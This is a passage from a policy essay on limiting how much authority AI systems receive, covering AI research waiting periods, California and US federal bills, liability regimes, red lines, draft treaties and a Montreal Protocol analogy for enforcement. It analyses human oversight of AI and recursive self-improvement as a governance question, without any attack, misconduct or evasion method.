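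The rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", in Amodei's words, so a company could try to avoid it by splitting one large improvement into ten small ones. Lifland generously assumes that the wait would cover every improvement, however small. In that case, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a roughly similar estimate for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same group's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

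Some critics think no wait of this kind is enough. Häggström (2026), writing about pacing rather than authority in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's approach to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed stronger state rules on 18 November 2026. The state would set standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training to deployment, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown if an AI system posed an imminent danger that its developer could not or would not contain (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*,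 2026).

The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If the law used that definition, a company might escape the cap by having one employee click "approve" at the end. Regulators would then need evidence that the employee had understood the design, which is much harder to get than evidence of a click.

Newsom asked lawmakers to act within 30 days, before he leaves office. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations starting in January. Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent or the state uses another fast route. The US Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, including California's.

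By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a plan for uniform national rules on audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The November revision would let states set stricter rules and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

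The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to limiting AI authority directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency require the companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so June 2028 at the earliest, and some people in the field think AI could train its own successors by the summer of 2027. Until those measures took effect, the government would have to rely on emergency orders to halt dangerous work.

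### Liability and red lines

A government can also discourage delegation by making companies pay for any resulting harm. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, proposed this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers of systems that combine all three of high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face *strict liability*, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Weaker or narrower systems would face lighter rules. Aguirre would also limit capability by capping the computing power used to train or run a model.

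The supplier dropped its clerk because customers bore most of the losses. If it had to pay for all of them, it would keep her. Nobody would need to inspect its permissions, because customers who lost money would sue. Liability works less well for disasters. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only 1% of it, so it has far too little reason to prevent it.

Aguirre's scheme could also encourage nominal approval. If a company escapes strict liability by showing that its system isn't autonomous, it will want a person in the approval process whether or not that person has time to think. Amodei prefers liability based on fault. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't shield them from lawsuits. Under that rule,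 a court would have to decide whether dropping human approval had been careless.

A *red line* is a flat prohibition, such as a rule that no AI system may launch nuclear weapons. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists issued a statement in Beijing opposing letting AI systems copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. One of its suggested red lines concerns nuclear command. With less than a month left before that deadline, countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have agreed only to continue the talks.

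A red line has no threshold that a party could raise gradually, but compliance is still hard to check. No nuclear power would let a rival examine its launch software, so a ban on automated launch probably couldn't be verified. However, a country with missiles on submarines gains so little from automating launch that it would have good reason to comply even if nobody were checking.

### Draft treaties and the threat of sabotage

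The most detailed draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would regulate computing power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published it in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. The treaty would also prohibit some research.

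These limits fit together well. At 40% of their top speed, 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, which gives inspectors plenty of time. But an AI system running on the same 16 chips could exercise a lot of authority. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations for each fragment of text. If checking a payment took 1,000 fragments, the model could decide about a million payments a day, even with the chips at a tenth of their top speed. A country could fully comply with the treaty while handing control of its banks and weapons to the AI systems it already had.

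*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction* and argue that no state will make such a bid if every state believes the threat.

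This deterrent is aimed at large projects that rivals can find. It would do little against a state that merely gave existing AI systems more authority, because the state could do so on ordinary computers and rivals would have trouble detecting the change. The threat could even encourage delegation, because a government that expected a cyberattack on its data centres at any moment would have a strong reason to let AI defend them without waiting for approval.

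| Proposal | Limits authority directly? | Would others see a breach in time? | Does staying in pay? | What does a defector lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU oversight rules | Partly | Slowly, through logs and complaints | Yes, for firms that need European customers | Up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | Only over AI research, and only temporarily | Probably, with evaluators inside | Against American rivals, but not foreign ones | Permission to train or release models |
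| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Probably, with evaluators inside | Against American rivals, but not foreign ones | Permission to release models, and damages |
| Aguirre's liability | Indirectly | Usually only after harm | If expected damages exceed the gain | Damages, up to everything it owns |
| Ban on automated nuclear launch | Yes | Probably not | Usually, for states with secure forces | Nothing, unless the machine errs |
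| MIRI's treaty | No | Yes, for large clusters | If a state fears superintelligence more than falling behind | Its chips, possibly by force |
| Threat of sabotage | No | Yes, for large projects | There is nothing to join | Its data centres |

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Few of these proposals give a foreign government or company a reason to join. The economist Scott Barrett has long studied this problem, beginning with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it. In Barrett's theory, a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such treaties tend to have few members when cooperation would bring the largest gains, because outsiders then benefit most from other countries' efforts.

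In the earlier example of 20 firms, each member of a coalition of 13 gained 0.5 units by holding back, while each firm outside gained 6.5. A clause that ended the agreement if any member left would hold the 13 together, since a firm that left would then gain nothing. But the clause wouldn't attract a fourteenth firm, which would give up 6 units of business to reduce its own expected losses by 0.5.

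Now suppose that members refuse to deal with outsiders, and that dealing with each member is worth 0.5 units to an outside firm. With ten members, an outsider loses 5 units of trade, which is less than the net 5.5 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With 12 members, it loses 6 units and does better to join. The members therefore need to reach 12, after which each firm that joins gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to follow.

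Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way. Governments signed it in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound by it almost alone.

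Developing countries still had little reason to pay for replacing CFCs, so in 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to cover those countries' extra costs. By 2009, every UN member had joined. The trade restrictions were effective mainly as a threat, because countries joined to avoid them.

Other conditions were unusually favourable. American officials estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States was therefore like the firm that does better to hold back whatever its rival does. Chemical companies could also sell profitable substitutes.

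Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Finding the breach took about six years, even though monitoring stations around the world could measure the gas. When a company raises the threshold above which its AI needs human approval, it leaves no comparable physical evidence for outsiders to measure.

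### What could play the same part for AI?

Restricting access to chips is the most obvious way to enforce limits on AI authority. The best AI chips depend on designs, machines and factories in a handful of countries, most of them American allies. These countries could sell chips only to buyers that accepted embedded evaluators and the agreed limits. A buyer that refused or cheated would get no more chips, though it would keep those it already had.

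The United States already withholds its best chips from China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills Amodei supports that would tighten these controls. But a punishment encourages compliance only if a country can avoid it by complying. If China expects the United States to withhold the chips whatever China does, the controls slow it down without giving it a reason to join an agreement. A chip policy modelled on the Montreal Protocol would have to offer China chips in return for limits it could prove it was keeping. Those chips would also make China more capable, which the controls are meant to prevent.

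Access to markets is another incentive to comply. A foreign company must follow the EU's rules to sell a hiring system there, and California has similar influence within the United States. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in the state and are unlikely to follow different safety practices elsewhere.

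The Montreal Protocol also shows a limit of trade restrictions. Its members considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as some electronics, and decided that this wasn't feasible. Similarly, Europe can test an AI system sold there, but it can't tell from a shipment of car parts whether the factory's managers still made its decisions. A foreign manufacturer could therefore delegate all its decisions at home to AI and keep its European customers.

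Insurance could give some of those manufacturers a reason to keep to a limit. If a supplier's clerks prevent $5 million of losses on a million invoices, an insurer that knew this could charge the supplier $5 million more for dropping them. Dropping them would save only $2 million in wages, so the supplier would keep them. The insurer could plant mistakes to check that clerks were still catching errors, and refuse to pay if the supplier had lied. But insurers usually exclude war and avoid covering losses large enough to ruin them, and a company may go without cover unless the law requires it.

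Governments also buy a lot of AI, and they could require suppliers and contractors to prove that people still make certain decisions. This would cost public money but wouldn't need a treaty. However, a government can also use its contracts to punish restraint, as the Pentagon did, and a defence ministry can't penalise itself by withdrawing a contract when its own officers stop reading what they approve.

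These measures work mainly on companies. For armies, the available penalties are weaker and the evidence is worse, so an agreement has a better chance where armies gain little by delegating authority to AI.

### Objections

Strict rules may protect the companies that are already ahead. If an embedded team costs $5 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $10 billion. The *MisAnthropic Statement*, which several prominent critics and supporters of AI signed in November 2026, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and trying to amass power. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but exemptions create new gaps. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. Brookings reports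 fears that companies will stay just below these thresholds. A bank that gave a small model control of its lending would also fall outside the law, however much authority the model had.

Enforcement also gives power to the enforcer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes letting a government agency block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration grounds unsafe aircraft, with safeguards against political favouritism. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. A government that labelled a supplier a danger for criticising it in public could misuse a licensing system too.

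Unlimited delegation can also concentrate power. Amodei warned that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse, and he wants courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons. A law that limited companies but exempted the military would leave this danger in place.

Limits can also deprive people of the benefits of AI. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of approval before release, arguing that this leaves more room for experiment. A limit on authority should give up less than a pause in development, because people can still use the most capable system and only have to approve what it does. But requiring approval can make results worse. Suppose an AI chooses the wrong treatment for 1% of patients. A doctor who catches half of these mistakes, but wrongly overrules 3% of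 the good choices, raises the error rate to about 3.5%. An agreement would need a way to drop approval where it does harm, and companies would use the same procedure to escape approval that was merely expensive.

Countries that don't sign are the hardest problem for any agreement on AI research. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China allows, and that the United States therefore needs an international deal. Agreements on most other kinds of work can survive with some countries outside them. If foreign suppliers replace their clerks with AI, members may lose customers, but they can change their rules if the losses become too great. They might not get that chance if an outsider let AI run its research and built a system that nobody else could match.
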